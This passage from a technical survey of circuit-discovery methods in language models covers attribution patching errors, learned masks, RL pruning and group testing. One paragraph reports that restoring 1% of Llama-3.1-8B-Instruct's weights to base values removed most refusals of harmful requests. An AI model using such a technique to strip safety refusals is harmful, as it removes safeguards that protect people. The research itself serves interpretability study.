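Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. They also tested RelP on learned features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

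The gains for attention outputs were smaller. A likely reason is that RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so its backward pass doesn't capture how components change which tokens a later head attends to. AtP* instead recomputes those weights. RelP also needs suitable rules chosen for each model architecture, and Jafari and colleagues think that better rules for attention could reduce the gap.

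### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang start from the terms that attribution patching drops. The error is

E(c) − Ê(c) = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The first term measures how much the score curves in the direction of the patch. The remainder Φ(δ) is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the patch and L₃ bounds how quickly the curvature changes along the way. Doubling the patch quadruples the first term but can multiply the bound on the remainder by eight.

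To decide which estimates to trust, they divide the curvature term by the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Ê(c)|)

A reliability score R well below 1 means the leading error is small relative to the estimate. When R is near 1, the error could cancel the estimate or double it. In the saturated-attention example, R is about 4, which is a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable. In tests on Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large.

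Zhang and Wang conclude that the response of the whole downstream network dominates the error, and that local repairs such as those in AtP* are structurally incomplete. They compared the curvature of the score with respect to a neuron's input z with f″(z), the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. In three models, the score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than f″(z), and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with only f″(z) takes little compute, but it produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

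The numbers show that f″(z) is useless as a predictor, but they don't fully separate local from downstream causes. By the chain rule, the curvature of the score with respect to z is

s′ f″(z) + s″ f′(z)²

where s′ and s″ are the first and second derivatives of the score with respect to the neuron's output. The comparison leaves out s′, so some of the mismatch only reflects how strongly different neurons influence the score. Another of their results points towards the activation function. In Pythia-410M the median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched them after it. The network downstream of the neuron is the same in both cases.

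Their direct test of AtP* is similarly limited because it patched head outputs, while the softmax repair is for queries and keys. On Pythia-410M, AtP* cut the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the correction described below cut it to 1.0%.

### Adding the curvature back

The proposed correction is to calculate the curvature term and add it to the estimate:

Ê₂(c) = ∇s(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

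Two backward passes are enough to compute the second-order term, without forming the full Hessian H. The first gives the gradient ∇s(a). The second differentiates the product ∇s(a)·δ, which gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Multiplying Hδ by δ gives the term.

One correction is not always enough. In the saturated-attention example, it moves the estimate only from −0.04 to −0.20, while the true effect is −1.76, because the curve is nearly straight at the starting point and bends later. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and measures a new slope and curvature at the start of each, which lowers the upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². With five steps, the estimate is −1.84, within 5% of the true effect.

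GPT-2 small's IOI circuit provides a real, intermediate example. Head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated tokens, has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174, which ranks the head 27th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 indicates that this estimate is unreliable, and one correction raises it to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The corrected estimate is still only about half the true effect, but the head would now make most shortlists.

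Across all attention heads, a single correction reduced the median error by 72% in Pythia-410M, 75% in GPT-2 small and 90% in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. For neurons patched before the activation function, the reductions were 56–67%. These figures include many components with little influence on the behaviour. The next table covers only the five components with the largest true effects, and gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

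| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
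| Gemma-2-9B, factual prompts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well on IOI in most models but barely helps on factual prompts, where the corruption replaces one token with a random one. On Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error.

More steps should eventually bring the Pythia error close to zero, but the improvement flattens out. Averaging the slopes along each head's own path does no better, with an error of 17.3% at 10 steps and 18.5% at 35. Part of that error probably comes from something other than the curvature between steps.

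The compute required depends on what the second backward pass calculates. Zhang and Wang's timings, which cover all components together, are about 2.8 times those of attribution patching, or roughly 1,100 forward-pass equivalents in the running example. However, multiplying the Hessian by every head's δ at once mixes each head's own curvature with its interactions with other heads. Isolating one head's curvature takes a separate backward pass, equivalent to two forward passes, while patching that head exactly takes only one forward pass and has no approximation error. Isolating the curvature of all 1,024 heads on 100 pairs would therefore take about 204,800 forward-pass equivalents, twice the exact sweep's total.

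The batched correction therefore gives a better first ranking, but an exact run is better for an individual head with a high reliability score. Zhang and Wang instead propose correcting only the flagged components, and report that this captures 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. But the reliability score already contains the curvature term, so anyone who has calculated the score can apply the correction with no extra computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) later uses exact runs on some components to learn the errors in the gradient estimates for the rest.

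## Learning which components to keep

Even perfect estimates of each component's individual effect would not be enough to identify a circuit, because the value of a component depends on which others are present, as with the backup heads in the IOI circuit. Some researchers therefore optimise the whole set of components instead of scoring each one separately.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how far GPT-2 small departs from additivity. They patched pairs of attention heads and pairs of whole MLP layers, then subtracted the sum of the two individual effects from the joint effect. The joint effect was larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others.

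Learned masks let researchers search for a set of components without testing every combination. They give each component a number that gradient descent can adjust, in place of a choice between keeping the component and patching it.

### A continuous mask on every edge

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gave every edge a mask z between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its ordinary activation, at 0 it carries the corrupted one, and in between it carries a blend. Component v then receives

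input(v) = Σᵤ [z(u→v) · u + (1 − z(u→v)) · u(x′)]

where the sum runs over all earlier components, u is a component's output in the current masked run, and u(x′) is its output on the corrupted prompt. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every mask, so gradient descent can adjust them all together. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The goal is to find the set of edges C that solves

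minimise the average of KL(G‖C), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

Here G is the full graph, |C| and |G| are numbers of edges, and c is the required sparsity, the share of edges to remove. During training, a penalty takes the place of the constraint:

loss = KL(G‖C) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The current sparsity is s, and the target sparsity t rises gradually from zero. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also change during training to keep s close to t.

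Learning the masks can succeed where single scores fail, as in the earlier three-head example, where C can get the same information from either A or B. Let a and b be the masks on A → C and B → C, and let the KL be 0.9(1 − a)(1 − b). When both masks are 1, the slope of the KL with respect to each is zero, so pruning by gradient score would discard both edges and raise the KL to 0.9.

Adding a penalty of 0.45(a + b) lowers both masks to about 0.5, where random noise makes one larger than the other. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the slope of the total loss is −0.09 for a and +0.09 for b. Gradient descent therefore raises a and lowers b until only A → C remains and the KL is zero.

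The real method draws each mask at random around a learned value, so that many draws are exactly 0 or 1. This limits the damage from rounding the masks at the end. Bhaskar and colleagues also added a mask for each component's entire output, because high sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone.

A run on GPT-2 small takes 3,000 steps, each with 32 prompt pairs. The masked runs and their backward passes use as much compute as 288,000 forward passes, about a tenth of what an exact sweep of the edges on 100 pairs needs.

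### Results on GPT-2 and CodeLlama

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small, using separate prompts to find the circuits and to test them. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of ACDC's circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also did clearly better on Greater-Than. Its advantage was small on two simpler tasks, single-template IOI and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

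The next table gives KL and search time on the 30-template task, with 96.6% of edges removed and one H100 GPU:

| Method | 200 prompt pairs | 400 prompt pairs | 100,000 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92, 5.2 hours | 0.88, 11.3 hours | not run |
| EAP | 3.47, 21 seconds | 3.66, 43 seconds | 3.78, 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25, 46 minutes | 0.22, 49 minutes | 0.20, 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with the number of prompts because the number of training steps is fixed. With few prompts, EAP is far faster, but its circuits are much worse. The comparison did not include EAP-IG, which usually finds better circuits than EAP.

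The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for code with about 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit with written instructions in the prompt and another with three worked examples:

| | Instructions | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in circuit | 1,041 | 1,464 |
| Full model's accuracy | 82.0% | 89.3% |
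| Circuit's accuracy | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| Same answer as full model | 90.0% | 91.3% |

These circuits contain less than 0.04% of the edges. They give a different answer from the model on about one prompt in ten, which is more often than their accuracy suggests. The two circuits share 653 edges, so the model probably uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours. ACDC would have had to test up to 3.9 million edges one after another.

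### Finding the set with the largest joint effect

Edge Pruning looks for a small set that preserves a behaviour when everything else is patched. Yan and colleagues do the opposite and look for a small set that changes the behaviour most when patched. Their masks therefore run the other way, with 1 meaning fully patched. If ℓ(m) is the joint effect under masks m, they minimise

1 / (1 + ℓ(m)) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

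The λ₁ term favours small sets. The λ₂ term pushes each mask towards 0 or 1, because it is largest when the mask is 0.5 and zero at those two values. Both weights grow during training, which stops once few enough masks exceed 0.5.

One test measured gender bias in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. The prompts were sentences such as "The technician told the customer that she", and the score compared a continuation that makes "she" the customer with one that makes "she" the technician. With 10% of the heads selected, learned masks reached a joint effect of 0.203 in 1.6 minutes. Ranking heads by their single effects gave 0.191 in 2.8 minutes. A greedy search that retested all remaining heads after each choice gave 0.208, but took almost six hours to build its sets.

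For attention heads, ranking by single effects gave a set nearly as good as the learned search did, and on Llama-3.2-1B it did better in one of the comparisons at 10%. The learned search's speed advantage is clearer on larger models. On GPT-2 XL, the learned search took 3.5 minutes and the single-effect ranking took 29 minutes.

The differences for neurons are very large but harder to interpret. With at most 5% of GPT-2 medium's neurons, the learned set scored 68 million and the single-effect ranking scored 103. The score is a ratio of probabilities, so it becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero. A score of 68 million probably means that patching made one continuation almost impossible, which is weak evidence that these neurons normally cause the bias.

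The largest model in the study was LLaMA-13B, tested on prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". In earlier tests that pooled heads and neurons, the search had selected almost only neurons, so Yan and colleagues treated each layer's MLP block as one component. The search selected eight of the 1,600 heads and two of the 40 MLP blocks.

### Masks from whole blocks down to neurons

Edge masks need a lot of memory. An ordinary transformer can add each output to the residual stream and keep only the running sum. With edge masks, every component receives a different combination of earlier outputs, so the computer has to store them all separately.

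*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) puts the masks on components instead. One training run learns masks for attention and MLP blocks, heads, and neurons. GPT-2 small has 55,465 of these masks. If a block's mask ends at zero, the final step also removes everything inside the block.

A search on GPT-2 small used 6.3 GB of memory and took 350 seconds, compared with 33.4 GB and 2,756 seconds for Edge Pruning. The method also ran on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU and removed 91% of the attention heads and 28% of the MLP blocks for the IOI task.

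On GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit kept 34 of 144 heads and half the MLP blocks, while Edge Pruning's circuit kept every MLP block. The smaller circuit matched the model less closely, with a KL of 0.47 compared with 0.17, and had a larger logit difference, 5.0 compared with 3.6. One likely reason is that the training loss includes a term that rewards a wide margin between the right and wrong names, whether or not the full model has one.

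Component masks also don't show which of the surviving components communicate. Haider and colleagues could recover some of this information by pruning edges afterwards. On IOI, this second stage raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1% and needed another 1.3 GB.

### One ranking for every circuit size

All of these methods depend on the sparsity penalty. Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set the target t above 1, an impossible sparsity, because training usually reaches a lower sparsity than the target. Haider and colleagues found that task performance fell sharply once the penalty weight passed 0.975 on GPT-2 small or about 0.85 on Llama-3.2-1B. Researchers who want circuits of several sizes also have to train again for each one.

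Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, removed the penalty. Their method learns a score sᵢ for each component, and each training step draws a random circuit size k. The masks are

mᵢ = σ(sᵢ + bₖ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the computer chooses bₖ so that the masks add up to k. Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For k = 1 their masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and for k = 2 they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The order is the same for every k, so a single run produces nested circuits of all sizes.

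Learning masks is closely related to the gradient methods. Arora and colleagues proved that, with plain gradient descent, the first update to the masks is on average a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later updates use gradients computed with the masks learned so far in place, so they can respond to interactions that the first update missed.

The standard setting for heads and MLP blocks uses 500 prompt pairs, one per step. Each pair requires one corrupted run, one masked run and one backward pass, so the total compute is about that of 2,000 forward passes. The edge version uses 5,000 pairs, or about 20,000 forward passes. Training older mask methods separately at many sparsities took about 50 times as much compute as the new method and gave worse results. The edge version scored 5.6 on the MIB leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, although this score rewards circuits for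 outperforming the full model.

This approach still requires some tuning. For neurons and learned features, Arora and colleagues found that Adam, a common training algorithm, performed worse than plain gradient descent until they changed one of its default constants.

They also applied the method to weights, using a judge model's ratings of the answers as the training signal. They searched for the weight differences from the base version that cause Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base values removed most refusals and lowered accuracy on a school-mathematics test only from 81.0% to 79.5%.

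### Reusing a search on new behaviours

Every method so far starts again for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, instead trained one neural network, called a policy, to prune GPT-2 small's graph. Training used reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and receives rewards. At each step the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge leaving one component, or stop. One run of the model then measures the new circuit's faithfulness f, and the reward is the change in

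w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is the number at the start, and τ is the target faithfulness. The weights w and λ make small circuits worthwhile only if they stay close to the target.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation) and then applied it to seven new ones without further training. For six of these, earlier studies had named specific components, and the policy's circuits contained most or all of them. Faithfulness was 0.997 for gendered pronouns but only 0.826 for a simple logic puzzle, whose circuit had 1,175 edges. Brief extra training on the puzzle raised faithfulness to 0.92 and cut the circuit to 290 edges. Policies trained from scratch for more than twice as long mostly ended with larger circuits, so some pruning skill seems to carry over to new behaviours.

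The policy does not yet save compute. Applying it takes about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it takes about 600,000. It would therefore have to be applied to about 100 new behaviours before its total compute fell below ACDC's. The extra training on each new behaviour adds about 40,000 passes, more than ACDC needs for its whole search. Even with that training, the policy found larger circuits than ACDC on nine of the ten behaviours compared.

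The policy also depends on EAP-IG to reduce the graph to 3,000 edges first, and it cannot restore an edge removed at that stage. Khadka had to leave out induction, the copying of a pattern from earlier in the text, because a faithful circuit for it needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

### Random seeds and missing edges

In the example with heads A and B, noise determined which edge survived. Bhaskar and colleagues saw similar variation when they repeated Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds. The circuits for each task had almost the same size and KL, but their edges differed. Two circuits shared 52–64% of their combined edges for IOI and 42–50% for gendered pronouns. Haider and colleagues found that components were more stable, with very similar heads surviving across five seeds on Llama-3.2-1B.

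As with ACDC, an edge's absence from the circuit is weak evidence that the edge is unimportant, because masks can end at zero for edges on a backup route as well as for irrelevant edges.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked their GPT-2 circuits by patching individual edges, and found that the circuit edges that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit. But they tested only edges inside the circuits, so the check could not reveal important edges that had been excluded. A low final KL doesn't rule these out either. It shows that patching all the excluded edges together changes the output little, which can also happen when large effects cancel or when the kept edges serve the same function as the excluded ones. For CodeLlama, checking the excluded edges one at a time would take nearly 3.9 million patched runs per prompt pair.

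## Testing groups of components together

Checking CodeLlama's excluded edges one at a time would take millions of runs, but a single run can patch thousands of components together. If the score barely changes, and the effects within the group don't mask one another, that run rules out the whole group.

When few components matter, most groups of moderate size contain none of them. In the running example, with 8 important heads among 1,024, a random group of 64 heads has about a 60% chance of containing no important head, in which case one run replaces 64 separate tests. Group tests also use only ordinary runs of the model, so they avoid the problem of saturated attention making gradients misleading, and they work with scores that have no gradient. For example, the score could record whether a program written by the model passes its tests.

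Testing groups could save the most runs when a researcher is looking for a component that another method has missed. In the earlier example, a shortlist contained seven of the eight heads, and finding the last one by exact patching could take 97,400 more runs. A researcher could instead patch all 974 remaining heads together and then keep halving the group that contains the missing head. That takes 11 group tests, or 1,100 runs on 100 prompt pairs.

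### Pooled blood tests

Group testing began in the 1940s, when the US army was screening conscripts for syphilis. The blood test was accurate and the disease was rare, so nearly every test came back negative. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. Only men in a pool that tested positive would then need individual tests. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the mathematics that grew out of this idea.

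With pools of size g, Dorfman's scheme takes N/g pooled tests and at most kg individual ones, because at most k pools can be positive. The total is smallest at g = √(N/k), which gives 2√(Nk) tests. For 8 important heads among 1,024, the best pool size is about 12. The researcher patches 86 pools, finds at most 8 positive, and then patches up to 96 heads individually, for a total of at most 182 runs on one prompt pair instead of 1,024.

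### The counting bound

A counting argument limits how much any cleverer scheme can save. T yes-or-no tests can produce at most 2ᵀ different patterns of results, and each possible set of important components needs a pattern of its own. If C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k components from N, then

2ᵀ ≥ C(N, k), so T ≥ log₂ C(N, k)

There are about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 heads from 1,024. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 64.7, so finding the right set takes at least 65 tests. Accepting some risk of error barely reduces this number. If all sets are equally likely, no method can find the right one with 60 tests more than 4% of the time.

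The bound grows roughly as k log₂(N/k), where k is the number of important components and N is the total, so dividing the model more finely adds few tests as long as k stays the same. For 100 important components among the 2.7 billion in the Chinchilla example, the bound is about 2,600 tests, a million times fewer than patching each component individually would take.

The saving shrinks quickly as circuits become denser. The IOI circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which gives a bound of 95 tests, so group testing could save at most about a third of the runs. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that once 36.9% of the items are positive, no adaptive scheme that guarantees a correct answer can beat individual testing.

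### Splitting groups in half

Binary splitting comes close to the bound by choosing each group in light of the results so far:

1. Test the whole set. If the result is negative, stop.
2. If it is positive, test half of the set.
3. If that half is positive, continue with it. If it is negative, continue with the other half, which must contain an important component.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one component is left.

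Finding one head among 1,024 takes 11 tests, the initial test and one for each of ten halvings. The researcher then sets that head aside and starts again. Finding all eight takes 88 tests, and a final negative test shows that there are no more.

The first few tests of each round provide little information. With eight important heads, a random half of the model misses all of them only about once in 256 tries, so the test is almost always positive. Frank Hwang's generalised version starts with smaller groups, for which either result is plausible. A simple variant in the survey divides the N items into k groups and applies binary splitting to each. In the running example, this gives eight groups of 128. Finding each important head takes one group test and seven halvings, and each group needs a final negative test, so the total is at most 8 × 8 + 8 = 72. Hwang's own method also adjusts the group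 size during the search. It needs at most about k more tests than the counting bound, for a total of 73 here.

| Method | Runs to find 8 of 1,024 heads | Runs to find 100 of 2.7 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1,024 | 2.7 billion |
| Dorfman's pools | 182 | about 1 million |
| Repeated binary splitting | 89 | about 3,300 |
| Hwang's method | about 73 | about 2,700 |
| Counting bound | 65 | about 2,600 |

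These figures are for one prompt pair and assume that every test gives the right result.

### Choosing all the groups in advance

Each halving depends on the previous result, so the tests must run in sequence. A lab with many processors may prefer a non-adaptive design, which fixes all the groups beforehand so the tests can run in parallel. In a common random design, each group includes each component with a probability of around 1/k. The simplest way to interpret the results is to rule out every component in at least one negative group and keep the rest. If the tests have no errors, this never rules out an important component, so the only mistakes are false positives.

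Suppose a researcher draws 100 groups and puts each of the 1,024 heads into each group with probability 1/9, so the average group contains 114 heads. A group rules out an unimportant head if it contains that head and none of the eight important ones, which has probability (1/9)(8/9)⁸ = 0.043. The chance that none of the 100 groups rules out a given unimportant head is 0.012, so on average about 12 unimportant heads remain alongside the eight important ones. Patching these 20 heads individually tells them apart. The search takes about 120 runs in two parallel rounds, while most of Hwang's 73 runs have to happen one after another.

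Identifying the heads with certainty in a single round requires testing many more groups. A standard random construction that works for every possible set of eight heads needs about 1,270 groups, which is more tests than patching every head separately. If a small chance of error is acceptable, the best random designs approach the counting bound for large N, as long as k is at most about N to the power 0.409, or 17 for 1,024 heads.

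### What noise adds

Wrong results raise the number of tests needed. If 1% of results are wrong at random, each test gives at most 0.92 bits instead of one, and the minimum for the running example rises from 65 tests to about 70. If 10% are wrong, the minimum is about 122. Coja-Oghlan, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues proved in *Noisy Group Testing via Spatial Coupling* (2024) that a similar limit applies even when each group can depend on earlier results. Identifying every item correctly with a parallel design can take more tests than this limit. They also found that 1% noise already has a marked effect and changes which group size is best.

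Lee, Pedarsani and Ramchandran (2015), in *SAFFRON*, simulated a parallel search at about the scale of Chinchilla's neurons, with 128 positive items among 4.3 billion and up to 2% of test results wrong. Their design found all 128 in each of 1,000 simulations, using about 830,000 tests. That is roughly 250 times the noiseless counting bound but 5,000 times fewer than individual testing. Identifying the positive items from the test results took about four seconds on a laptop.

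The guarantees for noisy group testing assume independent errors, so they don't carry over directly to patching. Patching the same group on the same prompt pair gives essentially the same score every time, so repeating the test doesn't correct a wrong result. Groups that share the components responsible for an error may also give wrong results together. Changing the groups or the prompts can help.

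False negatives are more harmful when testing groups than when shortlisting single components. One false negative can rule out a large group that contains an important component, and binary splitting never tests that group again.

### Many prompt pairs

Measuring a group's average effect over 100 prompt pairs takes 100 runs. Hwang's method therefore needs about 7,300 runs in the running example, or 8,100 with exact verification of the eight heads it finds. A full sweep needs 102,400.

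Attribution patching takes the equivalent of 400 runs for its estimates, plus 100 runs for each head on the shortlist. It therefore needs less compute than group testing if a shortlist of fewer than 77 heads includes all eight that matter. For the 2.7 billion neurons, group testing with verification takes about 280,000 runs. The gradient estimates still take the equivalent of 400, so the shortlist could contain about 2,800 neurons, or 28 for each one that matters, before attribution patching needs as much compute as group testing.

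Ranking components by gradients is therefore the better first step whenever the ranking is reasonably accurate. Group testing makes more sense for components that gradients rank inaccurately, such as whole layers, or as a second search through the components left off the gradient shortlist.

### When a patched run works as a group test

A patched run returns a number, not a yes-or-no result like a pooled blood test, so the researcher has to choose a threshold θ and call a group S positive when its joint effect E(S) satisfies |E(S)| ≥ θ. This is a valid group test only if |E(S)| reaches θ exactly when the group contains an important component.

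Testing attention heads as a group can miss heads that matter. Unlike infected samples in a pooled blood test, heads can cancel each other's effects when one raises the score and another lowers it. A backup head outside the group can also make up for the loss of a head inside it.

Weak effects can also add up to a false positive. Suppose that the important heads have effects of at least 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, and every other head changes the score by 0.02. If these changes all have the same sign, 13 unimportant heads are enough to make a group positive. If the signs are random, the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of the group size. A group of 128 unimportant heads then has a typical joint effect of 0.02 × √128 ≈ 0.23 and tests positive about a quarter of the time, while a group of 16 almost never does.

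The resulting limit on group size can matter more than the counting bound. If groups can contain at most 12 heads, covering all 1,024 heads once takes 86 tests. In the variant of Hwang's method, each of the k initial groups would contain 27 million neurons. Even if the effects had random signs, each unimportant neuron's effect would have to be less than about a ten-thousandth of the threshold to keep the typical sum below half the threshold. The figure of 2,700 runs is therefore very optimistic unless nearly all the neurons have practically no effect.

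The model also has to keep working normally during the test. Each stored activation comes from a real prompt, but patching a large group mixes activations from two prompts and may create a combination that no single prompt would produce. Later layers can respond to this mismatch, which may change the score even if no single component is responsible. Closely matched prompts reduce this risk.

### Using the size of the effect

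Sequential bifurcation, a method for finding the influential inputs of a computer simulation, uses the numerical value of a group's joint effect, which is lost when the result is reduced to a yes or no.

*Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) describes, among other screening methods, a procedure in which every input has a low and a high setting. Researchers run the simulation once with all inputs low and once with all of them high. If the output rises, they split the inputs into two groups and run the simulation with only the first group high. The rise from the all-low run to this run is the first group's effect, and the remaining rise to the all-high run is the second group's. This one run therefore measures both groups, and the researchers then split each group that has an effect.

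For patching, the clean activation can serve as the low setting and the corrupted one as the high setting. Suppose that, of eight heads, head 3 lowers the score by 0.8 when patched, head 8 lowers it by 0.5, and the others have no effect. Patching all eight lowers the score by 1.3. Patching heads 1–4 lowers it by 0.8, so heads 5–8 must account for the other 0.5. Four more runs, on heads 1–2, head 3, heads 5–6 and head 7, determine each head's effect, for a total of six patched runs. With 8 important heads among 1,024, the method takes at most 64 runs, one fewer than the counting bound, which applies only to yes-or-no results.

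The method needs effects to be additive and to push the output in a known direction. Engineers may know that raising a certain input can only increase a simulation's output, but researchers rarely know the direction of an attention head's effect. They could use gradients to predict the sign of each head's effect and group heads by predicted sign, but a wrong prediction would again let opposing effects within a group cancel.

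A more careful version adds a mirror-image run to each test, with every high input set low and every low input set high. In a language model, the mirror-image run patches everything outside the group instead of the group itself. Researchers can then analyse the data in two ways, and if they find different inputs each way, some of the inputs interact. Other versions control the rates of false positives and false negatives. Using unequal groups can also reduce the number of runs when researchers have a rough idea of the effect sizes beforehand, which gradient estimates could provide.

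### Two methods from software debugging

Programmers have a similar problem when a program fails and many events in the log could be responsible. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) presents AID, a method for debugging programs that crash only occasionally. AID collects the events that occur in every failed run and in no successful one, and uses their order to draw a graph of possible causes. It then reruns the program with a group of these events forced back to normal and checks whether the failure still occurs.

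Ordinary group testing gives information only about the events in the group. AID can also give information about other events, because the graph limits which events could have caused which. In one database connector crash, the logs contained 14 suspicious events, but only three were causally related to the failure. On six real applications, AID found the cause with fewer reruns than adaptive group testing.

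Transformers make part of this easier because researchers already know the order of computation. However, the graph rules out very little when almost every component can feed every later one. AID also assumes a single root cause and does not handle failures that either of two causes could produce alone, so redundant components would be a problem for it.

Delta debugging looks for a minimal set of parts that preserves an outcome. Andreas Zeller developed it in 1999, and programmers can use it to reduce a file that crashes a program to the lines that trigger the crash. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image classifiers. Its units are image patches or feature maps, which are grids of activations inside the network. The method sets a group of units to zero and checks whether the classifier still gives the same label.

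In their worked example, the label depends on units 2 and 4 out of eight:

1. Masking units 1–4 changes the label. Masking units 5–8 does not, so the search drops those four for good.
2. Masking units 1–2 changes the label, and so does masking units 3–4. The search therefore moves to single units.
3. Masking unit 1 makes no difference, so the search drops it and starts again with units 2, 3 and 4.
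4. The search drops unit 3 in the same way. Masking either of the remaining two changes the label, so it stops.

This takes 11 tests, three more than testing each unit once. The method saves tests only when it can discard large groups early. For M units, the number of tests grows as M log M in favourable cases and as M² in the worst case. When units contribute independently, DD-CAM tests them one at a time instead. The final set is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one unit changes the label, but a different set may be smaller.

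Across eight image classifiers, the method beat seven older ways of highlighting the relevant parts of an image in 15 of 18 comparisons. On 1,000 chest X-rays, its overlap with the regions radiologists marked was 45% higher than that of the best alternative.

Delta debugging works much like ACDC, but it tests groups instead of single edges. Like ACDC, it doesn't assume additivity, but its result can depend on the order of the tests. DD-CAM masks only units near the end of the network, so its success is weak evidence that the same search would work across all the layers of a language model.

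### Blocks and Hierarchical

The AtP* paper comes closest to evaluating group testing on language models. Kramár and colleagues tried two grouping methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each component they tested was a neuron or an attention head's query, key, value or output, at a single token position.

The simpler method, Blocks, resembles Dorfman's scheme. It randomly assigns the components to blocks of equal size and patches each block once. It then ranks the blocks by the size of their joint effects and patches the components one by one, starting with the top block, until the budget runs out. Using larger blocks reduces the number of runs needed to rank them, but leaves more irrelevant components to test in each high-ranking block.

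Blocks needs no threshold. If cancellation makes a block's effect misleadingly small, the block moves down the list but stays on it, so a large enough budget will still reach the components inside. This makes Blocks safer than binary splitting, where one wrong negative result can remove a component permanently.

The other method, Hierarchical, uses nested blocks. With 1,024 heads, it could start with 16 blocks of 64, then divide each into four blocks of 16, those into blocks of 4, and those into single heads. It patches the 16 large blocks first, then prioritizes the parts of whichever block had the largest effect. If the important heads stand out clearly at every level, each takes 12 more runs to find, so finding all eight takes 16 + 8 × 12 = 112 runs. Hwang's method needs about 73, partly because it deduces which half contains the component when the other half tests negative. Hierarchical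 measures every part of each block it divides, so it relies less on any single result.

The Hierarchical method never gives a part higher priority than the block it came from. Kramár and colleagues added this rule because they patched many blocks in each batch. Without the rule, the computer could test a block much later than it would if it tested one block at a time.

Both methods assume that effects are roughly additive and need new runs for every prompt pair. They found important components with less compute than patching in random order but more than attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues still recommend trying Blocks on a single prompt pair when the components are whole layers at each token position. With 80 layers and 1,024 positions, patching each component separately takes 81,920 runs. If ten components matter, Dorfman's formula gives about 1,800 runs.

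### Few direct uses on language-model circuits

No published study seems to have used Hwang's method or a non-adaptive group-testing design to find a circuit in a language model. A few recent studies use parts of the idea.

*K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) searched Gemma-9B for heads involved in grammar and arithmetic. The algorithm first finds the layers that matter most by removing all the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time. It then removes every head in those layers and restores random subsets, starting with half of the heads. If the worst of ten subsets restores too little performance, the algorithm discards all the heads in that subset. Otherwise it moves on to smaller subsets, down to ten heads.

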